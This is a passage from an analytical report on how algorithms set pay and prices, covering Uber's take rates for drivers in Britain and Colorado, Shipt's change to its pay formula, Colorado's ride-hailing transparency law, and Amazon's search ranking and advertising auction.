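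The BBC's *'Impossible' to make ends meet, Uber drivers say* describes a similar check in Bristol, in which reporters requested a short trip while eight drivers watched their phones. Uber quoted the passenger £7.90 and offered drivers as little as £4.70. The BBC put Uber's cut at around 47%, but these figures give 40.5% (£3.20 ÷ £7.90). Uber replied that such rates did not hold over a whole week. It said it now kept slightly more than before on some trips, and less than 25% or even nothing on others, to make drivers more likely to accept.

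Uber has not published all the inputs to its pay calculation. The known ones include the start and end of the trip, the time, and the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel. The App Drivers and Couriers Union feared that Uber would also use drivers' past behaviour to identify who would work for less. Uber told Computer Weekly that it was "categorically false" that the algorithm used personal data or profiling. A year later its chief executive described to investors the "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based partly on "behavioral patterns that they're showing us". Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’* reports his denial that these patterns affect prices. His two statements could both be true if Uber uses behaviour to choose which driver gets an offer but not to set the amount. However, he had also told the investors about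 "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Drivers cannot check from their own phones whether Uber uses their behaviour in either way.

### Recovering the fares

Uber still held the fare data, and the law in Britain and the EU lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit run by the former Uber driver James Farrar, makes these requests for drivers who authorise it. The Oxford computer scientists who ran the study worked with the group for two years. In a workshop, 15 drivers helped them decide what to measure. The final data came from 258 drivers and covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

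Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver, mostly tables from different parts of its systems. One table listed trips, with the passenger's payment under the heading "original fare", and another listed Uber's payments to the driver. Uber did not include a trip number linking the two tables, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their recorded times. They then divided the driver's payment by the fare to get the driver's share, and the rest was Uber's take.

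They could check this method against the older records, in which Uber's commission always matched the advertised rate exactly. From February 2022, the "original fare" column no longer held the passenger's fare, and the commission charges disappeared from the payments table. Drivers and passengers confirmed that the column held real fares again from February 2023. The study therefore has no take rates for the year before dynamic pricing. After dynamic pricing began, there was no fixed commission to check the matching against, so any wrongly paired trips would make the take rates look more varied than they were.

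### Hourly pay and waiting

Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. The Employment Tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld, counted all the time a driver is logged in and available. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay both ways, before deducting drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance, and adjusted the results for inflation.

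| Average hourly pay after inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The two rows divide the same pay by different hours, so their ratio is roughly the share of a driver's logged-in time that was paid. That share fell from about 60% to 53%. If it had stayed at 60%, hourly pay including waiting would have fallen by about 66p instead of £3.14. By this rough calculation, longer waits caused about four-fifths of the fall.

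Uber does not pay drivers for waiting, so it can add drivers at little cost to itself. Passengers get a car sooner, but each driver gets a smaller share of the work. Several drivers in the workshop blamed recruitment, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the study have spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

Drivers can see that they are waiting longer, but not why. Demand may have fallen, Uber may have recruited more drivers, or the app may be passing over people who have refused trips. One driver described turning down two jobs, hearing nothing, and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" A driver who suspects this may accept a poor offer even if the suspicion is wrong.

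### How a steady average can hide a larger take

After the change, Uber's mean take rate was still 25%, as the company says. The median was 29%, meaning that Uber took at least that share on half of trips. The mean is lower because Uber takes very little on some trips and loses money on others, when it pays the driver more than the passenger paid. Uber took 40% to 50% of the fare on many trips and more than half on some. Only 46% of drivers kept an average of 75% or more of the fare.

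The mean rate can also stay the same while Uber keeps a larger share of the money, because the mean counts cheap and expensive trips equally. Suppose Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The mean rate is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

| | Fare | Uber's take at a fixed 25% | Uber's take at varying rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | £10 | £2.50 | £1 (10%) |
| Long trip | £40 | £10 | £16 (40%) |
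| Both trips | £50 | £12.50 | £17 |
| Mean of the two rates | | 25% | 25% |
| Share of all the money | | 25% | 34% |

The driver earns £33 instead of £37.50, but Uber can truthfully report an unchanged average rate of 25%. The last row shows the pooled rate, which is Uber's total take divided by total fares. This rate determines how much drivers earn from a given total in fares.

Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the real data, where take rates were higher on trips that cost the passenger more per minute. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off*, Binns says that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute".

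The evidence for that last claim is weaker than it sounds, because the published chart groups trips by Uber's share rather than by fare. For example, suppose four trips of equal length cover every combination of a £10 or £20 fare and £8 or £12 in driver pay. Uber's share is lowest, at −20%, on the trip with the £10 fare and £12 pay, and highest, at 60%, on the trip with the £20 fare and £8 pay. A chart grouped by Uber's share would therefore show higher fares and lower pay at the top than at the bottom, even though drivers earn £10 on average at either fare.

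In this example the mean rate is again 25%, the median is 30%, and Uber keeps £20 of the £60, a pooled rate of 33%. These numbers resemble Uber's even though nobody in the example set out to take more from expensive trips. When fares and pay vary separately, the mean of the rates tends to understate the pooled rate. The study gives the mean and the median but not the pooled rate, so it establishes that a steady average could be hiding a larger take, but not how much larger.

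### What Uber kept per hour

The study also measures Uber's part of the surplus in pounds, by subtracting drivers' pay from fares for each hour they spent on trips. Before Uber paid for its staff, software and other overheads, this surplus averaged £8.47 an hour between January 2020 and February 2022 and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, a rise of 38%. Since the average take rate had barely moved, the researchers attributed the rise to the higher take rates on more expensive trips.

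Higher fares would have had a similar effect, since 25% of a bigger fare is more money. The study adjusts hourly pay for inflation using the retail prices index, an official measure of British prices, but does not mention doing so for these figures. That index rose by about 28% between early 2021 and early 2024, roughly the midpoints of the two periods. If the figures are unadjusted, £8.47 in the first period was worth about £10.84 in the second, and the real rise was about 8%.

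The choice of baseline may explain the rest. In the drivers' records, Uber's commission was 20% before 2021 and 25% afterwards, so the first period includes a year at the lower rate. If fares and hours were spread evenly over that period, a 25% commission throughout would have raised the £8.47 by about a tenth. The true effect is probably smaller, because the pandemic reduced driving in 2020. Even so, inflation and the earlier commission rise could together explain most of the 38%.

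The researchers also assumed that Uber's other costs per trip stayed about the same. But Uber introduced pensions for drivers in 2021, and its share now has to cover VAT, the British sales tax. Any new costs like these would mean that Uber's profit per hour rose by less than its share of the fares did. The 38% figure for Uber's gain is therefore the least secure of the study's main results, although the press coverage could easily leave the impression that it was the best established.

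### Drivers who stayed

Averages across all drivers mix experienced drivers with new ones. To separate them, the researchers picked out the 114 drivers who had worked in every month from a year before the change to a year after it. These drivers' average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21.

The study describes this fall as larger than the 14% fall among all drivers, but a drop from £18.52 to £17.07 is 8%. The description would fit if the 8% is before inflation and the 14% is after it, but the study does not make this clear. The count of 93 and 21 is easier to interpret because it compares each driver with the same driver a year earlier.

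The eventual winners and losers had earned about the same before the change, but their pay then diverged, though the gap narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in hours worked or years of experience. Drivers who did as well or better had accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, and Uber's share of their fares was more often close to the old 25%. Accepting more trips might have raised their pay by shortening their waits. Or they may have received better offers and so had less reason to refuse them.

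### Could drivers still predict their pay?

An experienced driver learns roughly what a trip to the airport on a Friday evening will pay. To test whether pay was still predictable after the change, the researchers trained simple models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance, duration and time of day. They trained each model on one year's trips and tested it on another year's. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

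| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

Predictions became far less accurate in the year of the change and recovered the next year, so pay under the new system was about as predictable as before for someone with a year of data on it. As the researchers point out, drivers may be able to relearn pay patterns if Uber leaves the system alone, but the transition would have badly disrupted anyone who planned their week around the old ones. A driver also has far less data than a model trained on pooled records from many people.

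Some of the study's other scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that dynamic pricing made all the old pay patterns useless. A model trained on trips from 2017 predicted pay in 2023 fairly well (0.79), and one trained on 2019 trips did well on 2024 (0.83). A score as low as −54 often means that one of the model's inputs changed its scale or meaning between the two years. The fare column in Uber's files changed meaning in early 2022 and again in early 2023, although the study does not establish whether that caused the bad scores.

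Predictable pay would not reveal the split in any case, since the same £18 could come from a £22 fare or a £36 one.

### How far the sample can be trusted

The study covers 258 of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain, all of whom volunteered through a group that campaigns against Uber's pay practices. Drivers whose pay had dropped had more reason to sign up, so the sample may overrepresent them. It also skews younger than London's licensed private-hire drivers as a whole. However, the data come from Uber's files, so they avoid the faulty memory and exaggeration that often weaken surveys of people with a grievance.

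The study cannot establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, a limitation noted in the paper, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. A stronger test would have used the gradual rollout to compare cities that already had the new system with cities that did not. But Uber did not announce when each region switched, and most of the volunteers worked in London.

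No such test is needed for the variation in take rates, because a fixed commission cannot produce it. Only its start date is uncertain, since fares are missing for the year before the change. Uber told the BBC that it moved to a variable amount when it became a "merchant operator", selling rides to passengers itself. That suggests its share may already have been varying in 2022, which the study uses as its baseline for drivers' pay.

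### Uber's reply and the weekly statement

When the study came out in June 2025, Uber said that it did not recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It also said that its British drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of the year, and that the percentage it kept, averaged across the week, had been stable for several years. In November it told Burke (2025), in *Man shares breakdown of how much he earns from Uber*, that the study relied on "incomplete and selective data", and quoted the study's acknowledgement that it could not isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay.

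Uber is right about the cause of the fall in pay, and its claim of a stable average agrees with the study's mean of 25%. But Uber's reply does not address the spread of rates around that average. The news reports and Oxford's announcement gave the rise from 25% to 29% without mentioning that 29% was a median. The data were incomplete partly because the files Uber supplied had no trip numbers and, for a year, no passenger fares.

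Around the turn of 2025, after requests from drivers and the GMB union, Uber began giving each driver a weekly breakdown of fares and the amount it had kept. This is an improvement. The percentage shown is a pooled rate, which is Uber's total take for the week divided by the week's total fares. In the example of the £10 and £40 trips, the statement would show 34% rather than 25%, so a driver could see that Uber had kept more than a quarter.

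Uber's percentage still depends on how it is calculated. Burke reports one driver's statement for a week with £663.49 in fares, of which £450.64 went to the driver, £173.11 to Uber, £30 to charges such as tolls, and £9.74 to passenger discounts. Uber gave its share as 26.1%, which is £173.11 divided by all the fares. Binns and colleagues count discounts as part of Uber's share, because Uber chose to offer them, and leave out tolls, because the driver only passes them on. Their method puts Uber's share at 28.9% (£182.85 ÷ £633.49). Both methods are defensible, but a driver comparing the statement with the old 25% commission could reach different conclusions depending on which one is used.

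The weekly total also does not show how much Uber took from each trip. Uber tells drivers that its share changes from week to week with the number and kind of trips they take. They cannot use this to find trips where Uber's share is lower, because they do not see its share of any trip, before or after accepting it.

Uber has a sound reason to vary its share. Suppose a passenger will pay no more than £8 for a trip that the nearest driver won't make for less than £7. Under a 25% commission, the driver would be offered £6 and refuse. If Uber takes only £1, the trip goes ahead, and Uber can make up the difference by taking more from trips that drivers accept readily. But Uber could vary its share and still print each fare on the driver's statement afterwards. It would probably object that drivers would then start refusing the kinds of trips on which it takes 45%, even when the pay was good, and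 that it would lose the trips that subsidise the others.

The campaign group Worker Info Exchange calculated that Uber's average commission in Liverpool rose from 25.6% of fares in 2024 to 30.4% in 2025, while drivers' hourly earnings fell by 7.7% after inflation, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber commission rises nearly 5% in one year period*. If the Liverpool drivers are typical, Uber's average commission in Britain is no longer stable. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports an estimate by the economics consultancy Oxera that dynamic pay has cost affected British drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and reduced their real hourly pay by £3.44. Worker Info Exchange commissioned that estimate for a lawsuit it filed in Amsterdam in September 2026, so it is one side's evidence. The estimate also starts before dynamic pricing reached London, so it is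 hard to attribute the whole loss to the 2023 change. Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations in the lawsuit, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). Uber has the fare and the driver's pay for every trip in Britain, and could publish the pooled commission rate for each year since 2020 without revealing how its algorithm sets prices.

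## American drivers and delivery workers who pooled their pay records

British drivers obtained their fare data because the law let them demand a copy. The United States has no equivalent national law, so American platform workers mostly have to rely on what the app shows them. One person's records rarely settle an argument about pay, because a bad month can have many causes. Two groups of workers learned more by pooling their records, with help from university researchers. Grocery shoppers for Shipt measured a change in their pay formula, and Uber drivers in Colorado measured the share of fares the company keeps.

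### Screenshots of Shipt's pay

Shipt, a delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay by a published formula of $5 an order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods. A shopper who delivered $50 of groceries earned $8.75 before tips. In early 2020 Shipt began moving its workers to an unpublished formula, which the workers called V2. Shipt said V2 paid more fairly for effort because it accounted for things like driving distance and time spent in the store.

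Many shoppers thought their pay had fallen. The app showed their past orders but had no way to export them, so organisers collected screenshots and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the Shipt Calculator, which replaced the typing. Shoppers texted screenshots to a phone number, and software read the value, pay, tip and date of each order. After ten orders, a shopper could text "PAY" to learn how many of them Shipt had paid under V2 and what the old formula would have paid.

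The researchers could identify V2 orders without knowing how V2 worked. They applied the old formula to every order and counted the order as V2 if Shipt had paid a different amount. For one order in their published sample, with $187.55 of goods, the old formula would have paid $19.07, but Shipt paid $14. This test is stronger than the British before-and-after comparison because it compares actual pay with the old formula's pay for the same order, so a change in the season or in customer demand cannot explain the difference. But the test cannot detect whether Shipt also changed which orders it offered to which workers.

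The final data covered 5,271 orders from 140 shoppers, including 3,119 under V2. The average shopper earned 57 cents more per order than the old formula would have paid. However, 41% of shoppers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same shoppers tended to lose every week from August to October.

*Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), an early report by Coworker.org, the non-profit that worked on the tool, quotes Shipt as saying that average base pay was "consistent overall, and slightly higher in some markets". The Calculator's data are consistent with that claim. But the average hid a transfer between workers, with some workers' gains slightly exceeding other workers' losses. In Britain, by contrast, Uber's steady average may have hidden a larger take for the company. The screenshots did not show what Shipt earned from an order,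 so nobody outside the company could tell whether its share had changed.

An unpublished formula also makes later cuts easier, because shoppers can't spot them on the first order as they could have under the old formula. Coworker.org reported that by early October more than 60% of shoppers were earning less under V2 in the latest week, and that the average V2 payment had fallen by about 15% since Shipt moved everyone to it. One week is too short to establish a trend, but shoppers could not have looked for one without the pooled data.

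The sample was tiny compared with Shipt's workforce of about 200,000, and the organisers recruited through online forums where they were already campaigning against the change. The 41% may therefore be too high for Shipt as a whole. The estimates of hourly pay are rougher. Calacci and Pentland found that 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage, but they left out tips, which averaged about $10 an order, and counted any breaks between deliveries as working time.

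### Finding Uber's cut without asking the passenger

Uber made a similar change in the United States. It used to pay drivers by time and distance, but by early 2022 it had introduced "upfront fares", set by an algorithm, in 24 cities. Drivers could now see the pay and destination before accepting a trip, which many had asked for, but they could no longer calculate the pay themselves.

The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* reports that Sam Vance, a driver in Columbus, Ohio, shared screenshots of a 20.9-mile trip. The passenger paid $30, Vance received about $14, Uber kept about $13, and the rest was sales tax. Vance estimated that he would have earned about $21 under the old system. Uber's spokesman, Harry Hartfield, said that drivers would earn less on long trips and more on short ones, and that Vance's trips did not necessarily represent Uber's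 usual share, an objection a company can raise to any single screenshot.

A Colorado drivers' union backed a bill to make ride-hailing companies more transparent, but it failed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool the researchers built with the union to measure the share of fares that Uber keeps. The researchers first suggested that drivers display a code for passengers to scan and report what they had paid. Drivers rejected this because they could lose their Uber accounts if a passenger complained.

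The researchers instead used Argyle, a company that retrieves workers' pay records with their permission. A driver logs in to Uber through FairFare, which copies the driver's whole trip history, including what each passenger paid. The researchers checked the records by ordering rides from a colleague who drove for Uber, and the figures matched. Lyft's records in Argyle did not include passenger prices, so the study covers only Uber.

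The project with the union lasted 18 months, but the 45 drivers supplied records of 76,625 trips from January 2017 to November 2024. The reported average take rate is 30%. Readers can check this against the average amounts, because FairFare calculates the rate by dividing Uber's fee by the passenger's payment without the tip.

| Average per trip | All trips | Surge trips |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger paid, including tip | $24.71 | $30.64 |
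| Uber's fee | $7.44 | $10.38 |
| Driver's base pay | $13.60 | $13.80 |
| Tip | $2.82 | $3.36 |
| Remainder (such as taxes, tolls and bonuses) | $0.85 | $3.10 |
| Uber's fee as a share of payment without tip | 34% | 38% |

The last row is a pooled rate, which is higher than the 30% and 31% averages the study reports for the two columns. As in Britain, the average of the trip rates probably understates Uber's share of the money.

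The researchers also dropped trips on which Uber lost money, which has the opposite effect and raises the average. If Uber takes 30% on three trips and loses 10% on a fourth, the average is 20% with the fourth trip and 30% without it. Binns and colleagues kept such trips in their British data, so the two studies' averages are not directly comparable.

The take rate also fluctuated, peaking at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, falling to about 24% in 2024, and then rising again. This does not fit a simple account in which algorithmic pay increased Uber's share. The researchers could not test that account because Uber does not publish when each area changed systems. With only 45 drivers spread over nearly eight years, a few people joining or leaving could also move the weekly figure.

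Before showing drivers their own results, FairFare asked them to guess Uber's average cut. They guessed 55%, but the true figure for those drivers was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair. Drivers probably remember the worst trips, and those who cannot see what the passenger paid have little to correct that impression. Secrecy also hurt Uber, because its drivers believed it took far more than it did.

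### Who gets the extra money at busy times

Defenders of surge pricing usually argue that higher fares bring out more drivers and shorten the wait for a car. This can work only if some of the extra money reaches the drivers.

In the table above, passengers paid $5.93 more on surge trips than on the average trip. Uber's fee was $2.94 higher, while the driver's base pay was only 20 cents higher. That comparison is too harsh on Uber, because FairFare leaves out bonuses and Uber may pay part of the surge as a bonus. The remainder, which would include such a bonus, was $2.25 higher. Even if all of that went to the driver, the driver would get $2.45 more, which is less than Uber's extra $2.94. The trips were about the same length, so longer drives do not explain the higher fares.

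A driver can still earn more per hour at a 38% take rate if surge pricing brings more trips. Passengers may also benefit, even at a higher price, if they get a car that would not otherwise have come. Measuring those effects would require data on passengers who gave up and on drivers who started work because of the surge. Uber has that data, but the drivers' trip records do not include it.

### Colorado's law

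Colorado's governor signed a transparency law in June 2024, and its main disclosures to drivers and passengers began in February 2025. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) applies to Uber, Lyft and similar companies. It requires several kinds of disclosure:

- With each offer, the company must show the driver the pay, the direction of the trip, and the estimated time and mileage, including the drive to the passenger.
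- After the trip, it must show the driver on one screen what the passenger paid, what the driver received and any tip.
- Before asking a passenger for a tip, it must show the passenger the fare and the driver's pay.
- At least once a month, it must tell drivers how long they spent waiting, driving to passengers and carrying them.

A driver or passenger can sue over a violation and may receive $1,000. The law does not limit the share of fares that companies keep or require them to disclose how they set fares and pay. Drivers still have to accept or refuse a trip before they know the passenger's fare, but they can learn from past receipts which kinds of trip give Uber the largest share. Drivers in Britain cannot learn this from their weekly statements.

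FairFare's influence on the law is hard to measure. Two union officials told the researchers that the figures had helped them decide what to ask for and prepare to negotiate. They valued examples of trips on which Uber took 80% or more, because averages hid such cases. Calacci and colleagues could not trace any particular clause to their data. They also acknowledged that the officials might have been reluctant to criticise research partners, and that one member of their team worked part-time as an organiser for the union.

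Uber sued in federal court in January 2025, arguing among other things that the required disclosures violated its freedom of speech. The judge, Daniel Domenico, refused to suspend the law while the case continued, FindLaw reported. Uber also argued that the two figures would mislead passengers into thinking it kept the whole difference as profit, when part of it pays for taxes and insurance. Uber is right that a take rate is not the same as profit. But the state's guidance, the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025), lets companies add other information as long as it does not mislead or confuse, so Uber could print its insurance costs beside the two figures.

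When the law took effect, Uber stopped passengers from tipping during trips and told drivers that this would cost them millions of dollars a year. It said it could not let passengers tip before it knew the final fare. But the law allows a company to state what the driver "will receive", and under the state's November 2025 guidance, companies may accept tips during or even before a ride. Uber's reading was stricter than the law required, and drivers lost income if tips fell.

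Uber also withdrew benefits such as telephone support and the option to work in a chosen part of Denver. Westword's *Uber Claims Transparency Law Complicates Rides and Takes Away Driver Perks* quotes a driver and union member, Elliott Awatt, who found nothing in the law to justify this and called it "strictly retaliation". The law does forbid companies from restricting support or area preferences because a driver refuses trips, and drivers had needed a high acceptance rate to choose their area. But Uber could have kept the benefits on another basis. The state's guidance gives the example of a company that offers priority support to drivers who complete 100 rides in three months.

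Westword's reporters also took a test ride. The fare screen had not loaded five minutes after the trip, but an email with the figures arrived within a minute, and the reporters could tip immediately through the trip history. Awatt said that the screen appeared quickly on the driver's side and that his tips had stayed the same or risen. This evidence is limited to one ride and one driver, but it does not support Uber's warning that the screens would be too wordy to use.

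From August 2026 the companies must also report to the state every six months, giving the fare and the driver's pay for a sample of one trip in a thousand, or fewer if the state allows. The reports become public records once the state has removed identifying details and heard any objection from the company. They could provide the state-wide take rate that FairFare had to estimate from volunteers' data.

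The reports must include how long each driver spent driving to passengers and carrying them, but they don't have to include waiting time, which is needed to calculate hourly pay. Longer waits seem to have caused most of the fall in British drivers' hourly pay. A similar fall in Colorado could be almost invisible in the state's figures, although drivers could still find it by pooling their monthly summaries.

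### The proposal for an 80% share

The union's supporters wanted to go beyond disclosure. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1273* (2026) would have limited the company's share to 20% of each fare, excluding tips, taxes, tolls and airport fees. A Senate committee rejected it six to three in May 2026.

According to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* (2026), a sponsor said that studies showed drivers keeping an average of 40% of fares. FairFare's data do not support a figure that low, since drivers' base pay was 62% of what passengers paid, excluding tips ($13.60 ÷ $21.89). The two figures may use different definitions or periods, but a legislator who relied on the lower one would expect much more from a cap.

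Hartfield told legislators that about a quarter of Uber's Colorado rides lose money and that the cap would force it to double its prices. Uber and Lyft said that state requirements, such as insurance, already cost them more than 20% of each ride. If so, a 20% share of current fares would not cover even those costs. To cover its costs while keeping only a fifth of the fare, a company must charge five times what the trip costs it. Uber would therefore need to double its prices only if its costs were about 40% of the current fare, which is more than its average cut of 34% in FairFare's sample. Its costs could well be that high on short, cheap trips, where insurance and other fixed costs are a larger part of the fare. A cap on each trip would also stop Uber from using money from expensive trips to cover losses on these.

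Opponents also cited a National Bureau of Economic Research study of rules requiring higher pay in Seattle. According to them, drivers earned less because demand fell while more drivers competed for the work. This is the strongest argument against judging a platform by its take rate alone, since drivers can earn less from 80% of a few fares than from 65% of many.

Drivers Cooperative Colorado, a smaller company owned by its drivers, already pays the share that the bill would have required. It guarantees its 1,500 drivers 80% of the fare, according to KUNC's *New Colorado rideshare safety provisions go into effect this month* (2026). Its treasurer estimated that the bill would have raised drivers' pay across the state by $22 million a year. The cooperative shows that a company can operate on 20% of the fare, but not that a company of Uber's size could.

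### Different pay for the same work

Even an accurate published average doesn't show whether a company pays two people differently for the same job. The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for cases where a company uses data on its workers to set unequal pay for similar work without adequate justification. The cleaning company from the start of this report could easily do this, because its model already uses how often each cleaner refuses offers. It could offer $13 to a cleaner who rarely refuses and $15 to one who often does, and each would see only her own offer.

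Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup that an algorithm could learn the lowest rate a driver would accept, but said he had no evidence of Uber doing so. Uber named base fares, the length and duration of the trip, demand at the destination and surge as the factors in its upfront fares. None of these describes the driver, but Hartfield did not say whether the list was complete, and Uber's statements in Britain about drivers' behaviour left a similar doubt.

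The same Shipt shoppers lost money week after week, which suggests that the losses did not come from random errors in V2's estimates of effort, since those should have affected different shoppers each week. But a formula can disadvantage the same people every week without using any data about them. Shipt stopped paying a fixed commission on the value of the goods and began to pay for driving and time, so a shopper whose customers place large orders close to the store would regularly lose money. Calacci and Pentland found no link between losses and the shopper's state, the only other thing they knew about the shoppers.

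The best test would compare what a company offers two workers for the same job at the same moment. Uber sometimes shows one trip to several drivers, so they could in principle compare offers. The Colorado organisers considered collecting offers but decided against it, because each one disappears within about 15 to 30 seconds and often appears while the driver is on the road.

Colorado's new reports also will not show whether Uber pays one driver less than another for the same trip. In a sample of one trip in a thousand, a driver who completes 2,000 trips in six months would appear about twice. Across all drivers, the sample is large enough to estimate Uber's average take rate, but it includes far too few trips per driver to compare their pay. Uber could make that comparison using its full records, but Colorado's law does not require it to.

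## Amazon's product ranking and pricing

Colorado's receipts help drivers by letting them compare a ride's fare with their pay. A business that sells on Amazon can already make a similar comparison, because it sets the price the shopper pays and Amazon bills it for the fees. But it cannot see how many of its sales depended on its position on the page, and shoppers cannot see what they would have bought if Amazon had arranged the page differently.

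Much of what outsiders know about Amazon's methods comes from a lawsuit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) quotes many internal Amazon documents, but a court has not yet ruled on whether its claims are true. Economists have also recorded Amazon's search results from outside the company. Their results are research findings rather than allegations, though they have the usual limits.

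### How Amazon decides which offer a shopper sees

Amazon's store lists more than a billion products. In mid-2023, Amazon itself sold about 40% of the units, and other companies sold the rest. A search returns organic and sponsored results on the same page. Amazon ranks the organic results by its own estimate of what suits the search. In its early years, it favoured products with many good reviews and high click and purchase rates. Sponsored results are advertisements. Sellers bid for them and pay for each click.

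According to the FTC, 70% of shoppers never go past the first page of results, and phone shoppers often see only advertisements before scrolling. Data from outside the FTC support part of this. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* collected results for a set of searches every three hours from April 2024 to April 2025 and found most of the sponsored listings near the top.

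Several companies may sell the same product on Amazon. Software called the Featured Merchant Algorithm picks one of them for the Buy Box, the panel with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. The FTC says that nearly 98% of purchases go through this panel. Other offers, including cheaper ones, appear behind a link or further down the page.

A seller knows what it paid for its advertisements but not how many extra sales they produced. Suppose it pays 20 cents a click and one click in ten leads to a sale, so each advertised sale costs $2. If half of those buyers would have bought the product through the organic results anyway, each extra sale cost $4. The seller could stop advertising for a month and compare sales, but demand and competitors change from month to month. Its organic rank might also fall, if Amazon still counts purchases when ranking. Amazon can run a more reliable test by hiding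 the advertisement from some shoppers and not others.

The shopper pays nothing directly for the ranking. If the seller adds the $2 to its price, the page does not show that the increase covers an advertisement.

Advertising is one of four main fees Amazon charges sellers, along with a selling fee, a commission on each sale and a charge for storage and delivery. The FTC says Amazon reportedly takes close to half of every dollar from the typical seller that uses its delivery service. That figure is not comparable with Uber's share of a fare, because it covers warehouse and delivery work that the seller would otherwise have to pay someone else to do.

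### A surcharge in the advertising auction

On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states filed a second suit, about how Amazon prices its advertisements. The FTC alleges that Amazon told advertisers it ran a second-price auction, in which the runner-up's bid sets the price, but from 2019 secretly added a "soft reserve price", Amazon's estimate of what the position is worth.

Amazon confirms that soft reserves exist and describes how they work. A winner that bids more than the soft reserve pays the soft reserve. A winner that bids less keeps the position and pays its whole bid. Suppose a seller bids $5 and needs only $2 to beat the runner-up:

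| Amazon's soft reserve | Seller pays per click |
|---|---|
| None | $2 |
| $3 | $3 |
| $6 | $5 |

An ordinary reserve price of $6 would have kept the seller out of the auction, and the seller would have noticed. Under a soft reserve, the seller wins and can attribute the high price to a close rival bid.

The FTC alleges that winning bidders for Amazon's most common type of advertisement paid their full bid 30% to 40% of the time in 2021 and about 80% of the time in 2024. It puts the cost to advertisers at $20 billion or more, according to Reuters' *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026). The FTC quotes an internal note that describes the method as a "clever non-transparent way to charge first price".

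Amazon replies that no advertiser pays more than it bid, and that its campaign software has described the bid as a maximum since 2018. It says advertisers set bids based on the results they get, not on descriptions of the auction. It reports that between 2019 and 2024 the average cost of a click stayed flat after inflation while the average winning bid fell by half. It credits the fall to machine-learning models that predict which ads a shopper will find relevant. With these models, it says, a relevant ad with a low bid can beat an irrelevant one with a high bid.

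These figures support the FTC's case more than Amazon suggests. If bids halved and prices did not fall, advertisers were paying at least twice as large a share of their bids as before. For example, a seller that bids $4 and pays $1.60 has a margin of $2.40 a click, while one that bids $2 and pays the same price has a margin of 40 cents. The smaller margin is a loss to advertisers if bids reflect what clicks are worth to them. But if advertisers cut their bids because they had noticed what Amazon was charging, Amazon is right that they respond to results, and the bids no longer measure what clicks are worth.

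Amazon also estimates that advertisers saved over $8 billion from 2021 to 2025 compared with an auction that picks the highest bidder and ignores relevance. The FTC's $20 billion estimate concerns only the soft reserve, so both estimates could be right.

Amazon also says that nobody, including Amazon, can predict soft reserves, because its systems set them in real time. The Next Web's *Nobody can predict Amazon's ad reserve prices, including Amazon* points out that advertisers must then trust the auction. But the prices are still easy to explain afterwards. According to PPC Land, the FTC's new complaint describes a two-stage calculation in which Amazon first works out the second-price result and then applies the soft reserve. If so, Amazon could work out the surcharge on each click, as Google could with squashing, and show it on the bill.

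### The theory of attention rents

Tim O'Reilly's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* defines economic rent as income above what a competitive market would pay, gained through an advantage in ownership, information or power. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, and the economists Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato apply the idea to attention in their theory of "algorithmic attention rents". They argue that a platform becomes better able to extract money from users, suppliers and advertisers as it grows, because its software controls what users look at. Users come to rely on the first few results, and the platform can sell those positions even when a lower result would suit the user better.

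Suppose a shopper wants a phone cable. Two cables each cost their sellers $6 to supply, and Amazon takes a 15% commission. The seller of the second cable also spends $2 on advertising for each sale.

| | Best organic result comes first | Sponsored result comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $12 |
| Most the shopper would pay | $16 | $15 |
| Shopper's share | $6 | $3 |
| Amazon's share | $1.50 | $3.80 |
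| Seller's share | $2.50 | $2.20 |
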